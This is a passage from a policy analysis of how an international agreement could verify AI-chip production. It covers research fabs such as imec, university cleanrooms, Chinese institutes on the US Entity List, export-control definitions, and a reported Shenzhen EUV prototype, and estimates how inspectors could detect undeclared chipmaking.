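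An ASML engineer could probably see the increase at the next service visit, or sooner if the scanner sent its data to the company. She would then have to judge whether it mattered, since research programmes have busy periods. Customers would soon resent a supplier that questioned them about their products, and confidentiality terms might prevent ASML from telling anyone else. An agreement could require ASML to report each machine's exposure totals to the inspectors, who could ask the laboratory to explain them.

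Refusing service would be a stronger measure, but it would take time to work. A small run that needed only six days of exposure time in total might finish before the scanner broke down. A state that wanted to make chips year after year would have much more trouble, because it would need ASML's parts and help throughout.

### Buying tools and developing processes

Partners are a weaker check on the other two ways a research facility could help a secret programme. They would have little reason to notice if imec bought a machine for an undeclared plant, because their work would not be affected if the machine never reached Leuven. But imec buys equipment for the publicly funded NanoIC project through tenders, which leave a record that inspectors could compare with the tools on the floor. Inspectors would need to check the partner institutes as well, because the project legitimately spreads its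 tools over six countries.

New buildings leave a similar trail when a government pays for them openly. imec is planning another research fab in Málaga, Spain. *Malaga's IMEC nanoelectronics centre obtains building permit* (Triguero, 2026) describes a public contract worth over €168 million, a gas park and a dedicated high-voltage substation. Construction should last until at least September 2028, and installing and testing the machinery will take about 15 months more. A state could not secretly add a site like this to an existing institute, but people would learn only that it was building a research fab.

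The presence of partners hardly limits process development, because they come to imec to take the results back to their own companies. imec says it aims to turn research into technology that its industrial partners can use in products. If a company ran an undeclared fab using what it had learned in Leuven, neither imec nor the other partners would have seen anything unusual in its work there, so inspectors would have to look for the fab itself.

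### When access is withdrawn

Openness at imec is a policy that a state can end. Belgium could declare the line a matter of national security and send the foreign engineers home. Imec would lose much of its income and probably the cooperation of the toolmakers, but a determined government might accept those losses. The partners' earlier presence would then give no assurance about how the line was used after they left.

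A state that kept imec's partners would have to keep its secret run small enough to hide among their work. If it expelled them, it could use the whole line, but hundreds of companies would know that something had changed. At the capacity guessed above, making 10,000 processors with an immature process would still take about a year of wafer starts. A leading-edge wafer typically spends around three months in a fab, so inspectors who arrived within a few weeks of the expulsion should find many wafers unfinished. Inspectors would have less time if the state had started production before expelling the partners, or if it had a better process.

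A closure would not prove a violation, because contamination, an accident, new export controls or a dispute over stolen trade secrets could also lead a laboratory to restrict access. A verifier could ask for the reason and check whether the line's activity fits it. If imec had closed for repairs, most of the tools should be idle. If partner programmes had stopped but the line was still using wafers and gases at the old rate, other work must have replaced those programmes, and inspectors would have good grounds to demand entry.

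They would need to know what normal access looked like to recognise a sudden change. An agreement could require large research lines to declare which outside organisations work there and which areas they can enter, and to give notice before reducing that access. It could also give partner companies a protected way to report an exclusion, because a company might otherwise stay silent in the hope of getting back in. A slow reduction would be harder to interpret, since a state could let contracts expire one by one and blame each departure on money.

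The partners' value as witnesses also depends on who they are. The three chipmakers that imec names come from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Their presence might reassure Washington, but Beijing could reasonably suspect that they would keep quiet about a programme that suited their own governments. Under an agreement between rival blocs, each side would want witnesses it trusted, or its own inspectors.

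A verifier also couldn't apply this warning sign to an institute that never had foreign partners, because it would have no access to withdraw. Some Chinese state institutes may never have had such partners. If verifiers treated ordinary secrecy as suspicious, these institutes would always be under suspicion. Inspectors would have to learn what was normal there from their own visits and records.

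## University cleanrooms: what they can and cannot make

Few universities have lines like those at Albany or imec. A typical university cleanroom serves many departments and has one tool of each kind, often for smaller wafers. Students and visiting researchers book the tools by the hour, and many bring a single wafer or a piece of one.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a well-equipped cleanroom. Its users work with silicon, glass, organic materials and compound semiconductors. They can make patterns with an electron beam, with ultraviolet light on both sides of a wafer, or with KrF lithography, an older form of DUV that uses 248 nm light. The finest patterns measure about 10 nm. The university also lists tools for deposition, etching, ion implantation, polishing and packaging, so a wafer could go through every stage of chipmaking without leaving the site.

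The chips are simple, however. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CMOS Process* offers custom wafers of 4 to 8 inches (100 to 200 mm) with CMOS circuits, the standard type in processors. The circuits apparently have two layers of metal wiring, whereas an AI processor has more than a dozen. By the formula used for Albany, a 200 mm wafer would hold only 23 dies the size of an H100 processor, compared with 63 on a 300 mm wafer.

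The variety of work also makes a high yield unlikely. Traces of gold or copper can spoil transistors if they spread into the silicon, so fabs strictly separate the tools that handle different materials. A university cleanroom can have such rules too, but they are harder to apply with fewer tools and many more kinds of experiment.

### Writing with an electron beam

An electron-beam machine steers a narrow beam across the resist, following a design file, so it needs no photomask. It draws the pattern gradually, whereas a scanner prints a large area at once. Working from a file suits researchers, who may need only a few transistors and want to change the design the next week. A set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, but changing a file costs almost nothing. The beam can also draw lines about as fine as the smallest wires in a 5 nm chip, which are too fine for a KrF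 machine to print.

The drawback is speed. The resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose, and the beam delivers charge at a fixed rate, its current. The writing time is therefore:

time = dose × area written / current

A typical dose in electron-beam lithography is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and a fine beam might carry 1 nanoampere. If the pattern covers half the surface, each square centimetre takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so one layer would take 409 days. Even a single H100-sized die would take almost five days per layer, not counting the time spent moving the wafer and correcting the beam's position.

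A stronger beam writes faster. Many research machines can reach about 100 nA, which cuts the time to write one layer of a wafer to about four days. But electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam tends to be wider and less able to draw the finest lines.

A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but a smaller dose makes the pattern less reliable. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square of 10 by 10 nm receives about 620 electrons. Electrons arrive at random, so the number typically varies by about 4 per cent from one square to the next. With a tenth of the dose, the square would receive only 62 electrons and the variation would be about 13 per cent. Some lines would then come out too thin or broken, and a processor with billions of transistors has many places where this could happen.

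Multi-beam machines avoid part of this problem by writing with many weak beams at once. Photomask makers already use machines with about 250,000 beams. If each beam carried 4 picoamperes, the total current would be 1 microampere, a thousand times that of the single fine beam.

The table below shows estimated production at each of these currents, assuming, as in the Albany calculation, that each wafer has 15 finely patterned layers and the machine works 60 per cent of the year. Ordinary lithography would print the coarser layers.

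| Machine | Time for one layer of a 300 mm wafer | Wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single beam, 1 nA | 409 days | 0.04 |
| Single beam, 100 nA | 4 days | 4 |
| Multi-beam, 1 microampere in total | 10 hours | 36 |
| Scanner at 100 wafers an hour | 36 seconds | 35,000 |

At a beam current of 1 nA, a university would need 28 years to write one wafer. At 100 nA, it could write four wafers a year, enough for about 100 flawless H100-sized dies with the mature process assumed for Albany, but only about four with the poor one. A university that had never made a complex processor would probably not reach even the poor yield. Its cleanroom could make a few demonstration chips, but not, realistically, 1,000 AI processors.

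The multi-beam machine is a more serious concern. Its 36 wafers a year would be just enough for 1,000 flawless dies with a mature process, but would yield only about 40 with the poor process. The technology has a weak commercial record. Mapper, a Dutch company that spent years developing a multi-beam machine for writing directly on wafers, went bankrupt in 2018. But a government would care less than a company about the cost per wafer, so an agreement should probably list multi-beam writers among the machines that states must declare.

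A single-beam machine could help a secret programme more by making photomasks. A mask's pattern is usually four times as long and as wide as the one it prints, so the mask for an H100-sized die has a patterned area of about 130 cm². A 100 nA beam could write half that area in about 18 hours, and a scanner could then print the pattern on thousands of wafers. The mask would have to be almost perfect, because any flaw would reappear on every die, and finding and repairing flaws requires special tools. Even so, inspectors tracing masks to their makers would have to consider universities with electron-beam writers as well as commercial mask shops.

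### Zhejiang University's 300 mm line

Zhejiang University in eastern China is an exception to most of this because it helped build an industrial line. ICsprout, which operates a 12-inch (300 mm) pilot line, describes itself as a foundry that the provincial government and the university set up in 2021. It offers 180 nm and 55 nm processes, including versions for power chips and chips with built-in flash memory.

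Zhejiang University's call for research proposals, *浙江大学集成电路学院“创芯计划”开放课题专项申报指南* (2024), describes what appears to be the same line. It gives a longer list of backers: the province, the city of Hangzhou, the city's Xiaoshan district and the university. Neither description includes a wafer capacity, the first figure an inspector would need.

The call offers researchers either 300,000 yuan over two years or one production run a year at 55 nm. Each run puts many designs on the same wafer so that their owners can split the cost, and each researcher gets a small number of chips. Rows of identical processors would stand out in such a run, as they would at imec.

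Wu Hanming, the engineer who leads the university's chip school, argued in Zhang (2022), *12 英寸 CMOS 成套工艺公共研发平台建成,助力高校研究所成果实现产业化*, that few discoveries from Chinese laboratories reach industry because researchers have had no public pilot line to prove them on. He said the line would be used to train students, make small batches of varied chips, and test new Chinese materials and equipment in a complete process. In his view, a laboratory succeeds by doing one thing very well, but an industrial process can't have a serious weakness anywhere and shouldn't be called mature until its yield is good.

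The 55 nm line cannot make a modern AI processor, but a state could use it to make a much weaker one. Around 2009 Nvidia sold a 55 nm graphics processor with 1.4 billion transistors on 470 mm², or about 3 million per square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm², or about 98 million per square millimetre. Matching the transistor count of one H100 would therefore take about 33 dies of the same size at 55 nm.

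Matching the transistor count of 1,000 H100s would take 33,000 such dies. At 28 good dies per wafer, as in the mature case for Albany, that is about 1,200 wafers, which could be within reach of a pilot line. But 55 nm transistors switch more slowly and use more energy, so the dies would have much less computing power than 1,000 H100s. The state would also have to package, power and connect 33,000 processors, and the building that held them would be difficult to hide.

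Wu is more optimistic about old processes. He told Zhang that some Chinese companies combine 40 nm chips in one package and get performance comparable to that of 16 nm chips. He gave no details, and the comparison probably depends heavily on the task. Putting chips closer together lets data move between them faster and with less energy, but it doesn't make the transistors more efficient.

A state that chose this route would at least have a design kit. ICsprout published one for its 55 nm process in October 2025, with help from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and anyone can download it. ICsprout calls the kit's contents production-proven but warns that testing on silicon is not complete. It forbids commercial mass production with the kit and expects to support only small test batches for the foreseeable future. That ban applies to the open kit, but ICsprout also offers its processes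 as a foundry. The line therefore serves research and customers, and an agreement would have to specify which rules apply to it.

### Fudan University and two-dimensional chips

Fudan University in Shanghai is working on a material that might one day replace silicon. As silicon transistors shrink, they leak more current when switched off. Transistors made from two-dimensional semiconductors, which are sheets only a few atoms thick, can control the current more easily. In 2025 Fudan researchers presented WUJI, a processor made from one of these materials, molybdenum disulphide.

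China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026) reported in January that a demonstration line for WUJI had opened in Shanghai's Pudong district and was due to begin full-scale production by June. But WUJI has only about 5,900 transistors, and an H100 has more than 13 million times as many. Engineers would have to make enormous progress in density and yield before such a line could produce AI chips.

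The line shows a possible gap in an agreement. If the rules define chip production by silicon nodes, a processor made from another material might fall outside them. Rules based on computing power would still cover it if the technology matured.

Fudan also has plans for silicon. The Chinese trade newspaper CENA (2019) described a platform that the university's microelectronics school would build with Chinese companies to develop a new generation of nodes and train engineers. The platform appears to be separate from the WUJI line.

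### Buying equipment

Universities and research institutes may be more useful to a secret programme as buyers than as manufacturers. Dutch journalists have found sales of lithography equipment to Chinese research bodies, although the details are disputed. On 9 December 2025, the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that at least one ASML customer had links to the Chinese military (Yang, *ASML faces scrutiny after report ties customers to China's military suppliers*).

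Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* summarises Nieuwsuur's findings. In 2024 ASML sold a component to an institute in Chongqing that belongs to CETC, a state defence electronics group. That February ASML also delivered a DUV lithography machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which studies highly sensitive sensors. Nieuwsuur could not establish the type of machine or whether ASML had needed approval to export it.

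ASML replied in writing that the list contained "older, generic parts and materials" that needed no licence (Nieuwsuur, 2025). It would not comment on the possible customers. ASML added that the machines it sells to Chinese chipmakers use old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips, and that governments, not suppliers, have to judge which buyers threaten national security.

ASML's reply does not explain the Shenzhen delivery. Nieuwsuur had asked about five shipments, and Techzine names five customers, including the quantum academy, so that delivery was probably one of the five. It would be odd to describe a complete lithography machine as a part or material. The journalists may have misread an export record, or ASML's description may have been too broad.

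In *ASML deserved better*, the China specialist van der Lugt criticises Nieuwsuur for calling the components crucial without saying what they were or which systems they were for. She argues that buyers can often get old parts second-hand, and that the Dutch government doesn't have the staff or expertise to check every component. Both points are reasonable, and nothing in the published material suggests that either institute passed its purchase to anyone else. The sales show only that research bodies can buy such equipment, not that anyone is using it to produce chips in secret.

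Dutch export law would not reveal a diversion. In answers published by Nieuwsuur (2025), the Foreign Ministry says that a lithography machine needs all its parts to work, but that some are too common to control effectively. Exporters can generally ship uncontrolled goods to Chinese defence companies, although the ministry considers such sales undesirable. They must report signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction, but not suspected military use, because the European arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989 and does not trigger that duty.

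For goods that need a licence, officials review the product, the buyer and the stated use before the sale. Customs officers check selected shipments, and officials periodically audit companies with licences that cover many deliveries. None of these checks shows whether a machine is still in the same laboratory three years later. An agreement on AI chips would need inspectors who could visit the laboratory and compare the machine's serial number with the supplier's records. Spare parts would be harder to track, since a laboratory uses them up and a broken part may leave no trace. Inspectors could still compare orders for parts with the number of machines in the laboratory and how much they are used.

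Zhejiang's line would need particular attention. Because one of its purposes is to test new Chinese equipment, machines may arrive for a trial and leave a few months later. Inspectors would need to know where each machine went next.

### Training engineers

Universities contribute most to chip production through the people they train. CENA reported that a planned platform at Tsinghua University in Beijing would provide at least 1,600 places a year for teaching and practical training. The number of students could be lower, because one student may take several courses. The platform's partners included a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC. CENA described a similar platform at Peking University that would teach the whole process from design to manufacturing.

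Students at Zhejiang University can practise on the 300 mm line. The graduate programme *高端集成电路芯片设计与制造* combines this work with placements outside the university, and covers process development, design kits and yield improvement. Yield improvement is also one of the research fields in the university's *Zhejiang Integrated Circuits Innovation Platform*. Wu worked on seven generations of production processes, from 130 nm down to 14 nm, so the students can learn from someone with experience at much more advanced nodes than theirs.

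Engineers at every node have to trace defects to a faulty tool, keep hundreds of process steps within their limits and use measurements to improve the recipe. A graduate who learned to do this at 55 nm would not know how to run an EUV scanner, but would take less time to train at an advanced fab, whether or not the state had declared that fab.

An agreement could hardly forbid such courses, since ordinary chipmakers need the same graduates. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track key personnel would become unmanageable if it covered every student. Inspectors could instead track the much smaller group of senior engineers who have already brought an advanced process into production. If several of them left known employers within a few months and nobody could say where they had gone, inspectors would have a better reason to investigate than if student numbers rose.

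## Chinese state institutes on the US Entity List

A year before the Dutch reports about ASML's customers, the US government made formal allegations against several Chinese research institutes. One allegation was about buying tools that might end up in other organisations' plants. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence. On 2 December 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added 140 organisations to the list, 136 of them in China, in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024).

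Most of the 140 make chipmaking equipment or supply materials, gases and design software. The Bureau attached a special designation, Footnote 5, to nine that it connects with advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means 16 or 14 nm and below. Four of the nine are chip companies, one is a research subsidiary of SMIC, and four are research institutes: the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhangjiang Laboratory, and two "innovation centres" in Shanghai and Beijing.

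### The four institutes

The Institute of Microelectronics belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. It began in 1958 as a factory set up to help China build a transistor computer. ISES's *Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, a profile from an organiser of semiconductor industry summits, describes its current work as ranging from single devices and manufacturing processes to advanced packaging and chipmaking equipment. It has 11 research departments and also trains master's and doctoral students. Few research bodies would have so much of the expertise needed for an AI processor, but this is little indication of how many wafers the institute could process.

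Zhangjiang Laboratory is in Shanghai. The city and the Academy founded it in 2017, and much of its early work involved large light sources such as synchrotrons, which scientists in many fields use to study materials.

The Shanghai Integrated Circuit Equipment & Materials Industry Innovation Center is linked to an older research centre, ICRD, which was already on the Entity List. As its name suggests, it is meant to help Chinese suppliers of tools and materials. These suppliers need somewhere to test new machines in a real process, because commercial chipmakers are reluctant to risk their own wafers. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report that Chinese toolmakers often place their machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both. A centre that does this has an ordinary reason to own the foreign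 machines that a secret fab would also need.

The Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center is a company in Beijing, and less is clear about it than about the other three. The city has a policy of pairing an experimental chip line with a production line, according to China Daily's *Beijing E-Town Technology Corporation Limited*. The centre might be part of the experimental half, but that is a guess based on its name and location.

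The Bureau's entries list names, addresses and licence rules but not owners, tools or wafer capacities, so nobody could use them to repeat the calculation made for Albany. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) estimates that SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai each have a capacity of about 35,000 wafers a month. An institute with a line of Albany's size, at 10,000 wafers a year, would add little more than 1 per cent to the two fabs' output. China has no need to make AI chips at an institute today, but it might if an agreement put inspectors in SMIC's fabs.

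### What the United States alleges

The Bureau alleges that the Shanghai centre and Zhangjiang Laboratory "are involved in the development or production" of advanced chips, and that they help develop or produce chips for military use. It accuses the Institute of Microelectronics of supporting China's work on advanced chips and its military modernisation, including by developing or producing advanced chips for military use, and of collaborating with organisations on the Entity List.

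Because of the word "or", all three allegations would be true of a laboratory that developed a 7 nm process but never made a chip for anyone. The Bureau may also have had evidence of production, but it did not claim any. The part about military use is also very general, since the Bureau used the same words about 106 companies on the list, including several gas suppliers.

The Beijing centre, like SMIC's research subsidiary, faces a different allegation. The Bureau says that both "have acquired or attempted to acquire U.S. tools or components", and that these risk supporting advanced production at plants belonging to listed organisations. This allegation concerns procurement rather than secret production on site. The Bureau does not say that a particular machine reached a particular fab, and its wording would also cover an order that a supplier refused.

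SMIC set up its subsidiary in 2015 with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and imec to develop a 14 nm process. Despite its foreign founding partners, the US government treated the subsidiary in 2024 as a buyer for restricted plants.

China had not agreed to report its chip production to anyone, so none of these allegations concerns undeclared production in the treaty sense. Developing a 7 nm process broke no international rule either. The listings show what American officials suspected such institutes of doing for the chip industry, but not that any institute hid a production line.

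### How far to trust the allegations

US officials can list an organisation if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far below proof. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a mistaken listing could last a long time. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to invite comments beforehand, and it did not publish the facts behind these cases.

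The procurement allegation is probably the easiest to support. US toolmakers keep records of orders and deliveries, and the Bureau handles licence applications, so officials can build a detailed case when the exporter is under US jurisdiction. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials settled with the Bureau for $252.5 million over shipments to SMIC, according to DIGITIMES's *News Tagged SMIC*. The allegation against the Beijing centre may rest on similar records. The centre's intended use of the tools is harder to establish and would require other evidence, such as intercepted messages or an informant.

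The United States also had a strong interest in listing these institutes whether or not they had done anything unusual. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who worked on export controls, says the Biden administration aimed to "deny and degrade" China's ability to make any advanced chips. An institute that openly developed a better process would stand in the way of that goal. A verifier can therefore learn less from its listing than from a finding by an international inspectorate, which would have to show that someone had broken a rule.

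China's commerce ministry called the measures economic coercion and accused Washington of abusing export controls. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, reported that the government then restricted exports of dual-use goods to the United States, including gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use. *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies* (Li, 2024) presented the listings to Chinese readers as the outgoing administration's last attempt to hold back China's chip industry. On that view, the institutes were really listed for helping China replace technology that the United States had refused to sell it.

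The institutes' ordinary work is a reasonable but limited defence. ISES mentions long-term cooperation between the Institute of Microelectronics and researchers in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore, and many visiting delegations. A country with a large chip industry would have an institute like this even without military ambitions. But an institute that helped a restricted fab could have the same record of cooperation and visits, and visitors who come for lectures see much less than the engineers who work inside imec's cleanrooms.

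Outsiders may find this increasingly hard to judge. American Affairs reports that in 2024 China's semiconductor industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. The commerce ministry later put TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, on its own list of unreliable entities. Such measures would make sense both for an industry under foreign pressure and for a state with something to hide. The lack of public information about the Beijing centre is therefore poor evidence for either explanation.

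### What counts as a production facility

The United States could already restrict sales to Chinese chip plants without listing them by name. Its October 2022 rules, which the Federal Register (2023) summarises, introduced controls based on how the buyer will use an item. Whether those controls covered a research institute depends on the meaning of "facility" and "production".

The main clause is section 744.23(a)(2)(i) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will be used to develop or produce chips, and if the destination is a "facility" where "production" of advanced chips occurs. The clause applies in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and it covers any item subject to US export rules, including ordinary pumps.

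The clause therefore covers items used for development or production, but only at sites where production takes place. A measuring tool used for experiments inside a working 7 nm fab needs a licence. The clause does not seem to apply if the same tool goes to a separate laboratory that only develops processes.

Official guidance supports this reading. The regulations define a facility as a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's answers to exporters' questions about the 2022 rules describe a fabrication facility as "a building where the production at the restricted technology level occurs". The National Law Review quotes the guidance as excluding later steps such as assembly, testing and packaging if they don't change the technology level. Under that guidance, a laboratory that only packaged finished AI processors would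 not be a fabrication facility.

A pilot line is a harder case because it does make chips. The export regulations define development as all stages before serial production, including prototypes and pilot production. An institute could therefore argue that its line was still doing development even when it made working 7 nm processors. But the definition of production is also broad, and includes manufacture, inspection and testing. An official could reply that a line that makes the same processor week after week is producing it, whatever its owner calls the work. Neither definition gives a number of wafers at which development becomes production.

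So a site that did only development was probably outside the main clause, and a pilot line might have been, but both still faced other US controls. Some tools need a licence for any destination in China. Another clause covers a narrower range of chipmaking goods when the exporter can't tell whether a plant's chips are advanced, although it too applies only where someone is producing chips. An exporter also needed a licence if it knew that a laboratory would pass a machine on to an advanced fab. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so the exporter could not ignore obvious signs.

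This reading is somewhat uncertain because the Bureau describes the Footnote 5 organisations as involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in development or production that "would otherwise require a license" under section 744.23(a)(2). Officials may have thought that the clause already covered what the institutes were doing, or they may have meant only that the two measures have the same purpose.

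Now that the four institutes are listed, the licence requirement covers all their buildings and all their work, and officials will normally refuse an application. Footnote 5 extends the requirement to certain foreign-made goods. But McGuire notes that key allies are exempt from this extension, and that Dutch and Japanese controls on Chinese fabs are looser than American ones. A listed institute could therefore still buy some European or Japanese machines legally.

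The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves a similar definition to an annex. If the annex followed the American clause, a state could keep calling a pilot line "development" for years. A limit on the number of wafers would be clearer, but it would have to be very low, because even the poor process assumed for Albany yields about one flawless H100-sized die per wafer.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

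Defining a facility as a building causes problems when two buildings operate as one. Patel and colleagues describe a pair of SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips. The other is declared as running only older processes and can import tools that the first cannot. If wafers could cross the bridge for a few processing steps and then return, the listed fab could use its neighbour's tools without moving them.

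Patel and colleagues clearly believe that this happens, but their evidence is the bridge, and they don't document a wafer crossing it for a restricted step. A company with two fabs on one site may have good reasons to connect them, such as sharing storage or using spare capacity for chips that no rule restricts. imec is also planning an automated connection between its present line and its new module. Patel and colleagues are also suspicious of a chip startup that was building a cleanroom across the street from a listed fab, which is even weaker evidence.

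The bridge shows how a state could separate a research line from production on paper. An institute next to a fab could keep the scarce tools, and the fab could send wafers over for the steps that needed them. The fab could then produce chips without possessing those tools, even though the institute never made a complete chip. Inspectors could avoid this problem by treating connected buildings as one site and asking for the transport system's log. They would also have to check for wafers moved by van, which leave no automatic record.

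### How much a diverted tool could add

The Bureau fears that the Beijing centre will permanently transfer tools, which would not require a bridge. Patel and colleagues suggest that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them to a restricted fab. The tools could have a larger effect there than on the institute's own line, because a fab already has a stable process and hundreds of other tools.

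If an institute gave a fab an etching chamber like the one assumed for Albany, and the fab's output was limited only by the steps that chamber performs, the fab could process up to 6,300 more wafers a year. Even at the poor yield assumed for Albany, those wafers would contain nearly 7,000 defect-free H100-sized dies, about 60 per cent of the whole Albany line's annual output at that yield.

The real gain would probably be smaller than 6,300 wafers, because relieving one bottleneck usually exposes another soon afterwards. Even 6,300 wafers would be only 1.5 per cent of a year's production at one of SMIC's advanced fabs, and output could easily vary by more than that for ordinary reasons. An inspector would be more likely to find the extra chamber than to notice its effect on output.

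The purchase would be just as hard to see in trade figures. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024. A $100 million order would be about a quarter of one per cent of that.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States added seven more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including Peng Cheng Laboratory, Ji Hua Laboratory and an optics institute in Changchun (Federal Register, 2025). That month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also amended and clarified the December controls, though the rule is mainly about checks in the supply chain for the chips themselves.

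The House committee doubted that adding names to the Entity List was enough. It found that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese customers to newer "substitute entities", which the government restricted only later. It did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law. A research centre could also serve as a substitute buyer. The committee recommended extending each listing automatically to a chipmaker's affiliates, allowing sales only to the final user, and fitting tools with technology that reports their location.

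In September 2025 the Bureau extended its listings to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but that November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would miss some institutes, such as a research centre owned mostly by a city government and one-fifth by a listed chipmaker. The centre's engineers might still work with the chipmaker every day. Ownership is an especially poor guide to such ties in an industry where, by the committee's count, state-owned companies provided 69 per cent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

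McGuire and the committee both want broader bans on selling chipmaking tools to anyone in China. Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wafer bridge. They argue that once a machine is in China, exporters should assume any fab there might use it. Under a complete ban, officials would not have to decide whether a buyer was a laboratory or a factory. But an agreement that let China keep its declared fabs could not include a complete ban, because those fabs would continue to buy tools and spare parts, so inspectors would have to track each machine after delivery.

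Inspectors would also need the cooperation of Chinese toolmakers, whose market share is growing. McGuire thinks a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm. American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China could run with about half of its tools made domestically. Both could be right, since the foreign half would include the machines that are hardest to make. But records from ASML and Applied Materials would then cover only part of a Chinese fab's equipment, and inspectors would have to learn about the rest inside China. A centre that tests new Chinese equipment, as the one in Shanghai appears to do, would be a sensible place to start.

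## The Shenzhen EUV laboratory: how long a secret research project stayed hidden

ASML's records would not include an EUV machine that China built itself, and Chinese engineers may already have built a crude one. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

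Most of this account comes from two people with knowledge of the project, and other sources confirmed parts of it. Reuters named none of them, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government answered its questions. Two days after the story appeared, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised its reliance on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times pointed out, did not deny that the laboratory existed. The Global Times could have had many reasons for not denying it, so this adds only a little to the sources' credibility.

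The sources described a government project in which Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates other firms and state research institutes, involving thousands of engineers. In an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Nearly every material absorbs this light, including glass, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. According to one source, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the prototype operational by finding a way to get the light into its optical system.

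### Secrecy inside the laboratory

One veteran ASML engineer who joined the project received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who also had aliases, and he had to call them by those names at work. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. Huawei also keeps its chip teams apart so that few employees know the scope of the work. Their staff often sleep on site during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to phones.

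The laboratory took some of its parts from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment for sale on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk.

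These purchases expose a weakness in Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track EUV machines. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, which can be true even if the laboratory has parts from several. A verifier who counted complete machines would have found none missing. The records would also have to cover scrapped machines and major spare parts, including those that ASML's suppliers sell.

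### What became public, and when

Parts of the effort were visible years before anyone reported the machine.

| Date | Event | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | China starts the EUV effort and a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad | Reuters reviewed policy documents and described both in December 2025 |
| 2020 or earlier | Huawei recruiters begin approaching ASML staff in the Netherlands | Two employees told Reuters |
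| April 2021 | Lin Nan, an expert on EUV light sources, leaves ASML for a state institute in Shanghai | His later papers and patents are public |
| 2022 | Construction begins on three chip plants linked to Huawei in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen | Rumours in 2023, then satellite pictures in May 2025 |
| Early 2025 | The Shenzhen team completes the prototype | Possibly Chinese media in March 2025; Reuters on 17 December 2025 |

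An outsider could have learned from open sources that China was working seriously on EUV, but not that somebody had assembled a whole machine. Lin's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 it published an experiment that turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, slightly more than a Dutch research centre had achieved in a comparable experiment in 2019. That month the Changchun institute also advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin had moved to Shenzhen or had any formal connection with Huawei's programme.

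The Financial Times compared satellite images of the three Guanlan plant sites from 2022 and April 2025, visited the area and spoke to people familiar with the plants. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says one of the three was apparently already operating. Two of the plants formally belong to other companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FT*, so a search for buildings in Huawei's name would have missed them. None of these reports places the EUV laboratory in Guanlan.

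It is harder to say when news of the prototype itself first got out. In March 2025 some Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen. They said the Changchun institute was responsible for the optics, Harbin Institute of Technology for the light source, and a Shanghai toolmaker for assembly. They may have been describing the Shenzhen prototype but naming the wrong city, describing a different machine, or repeating an exaggerated rumour. If it was the same machine, news of it began to leak within weeks of its completion. Otherwise the prototype stayed secret for about ten months, until December.

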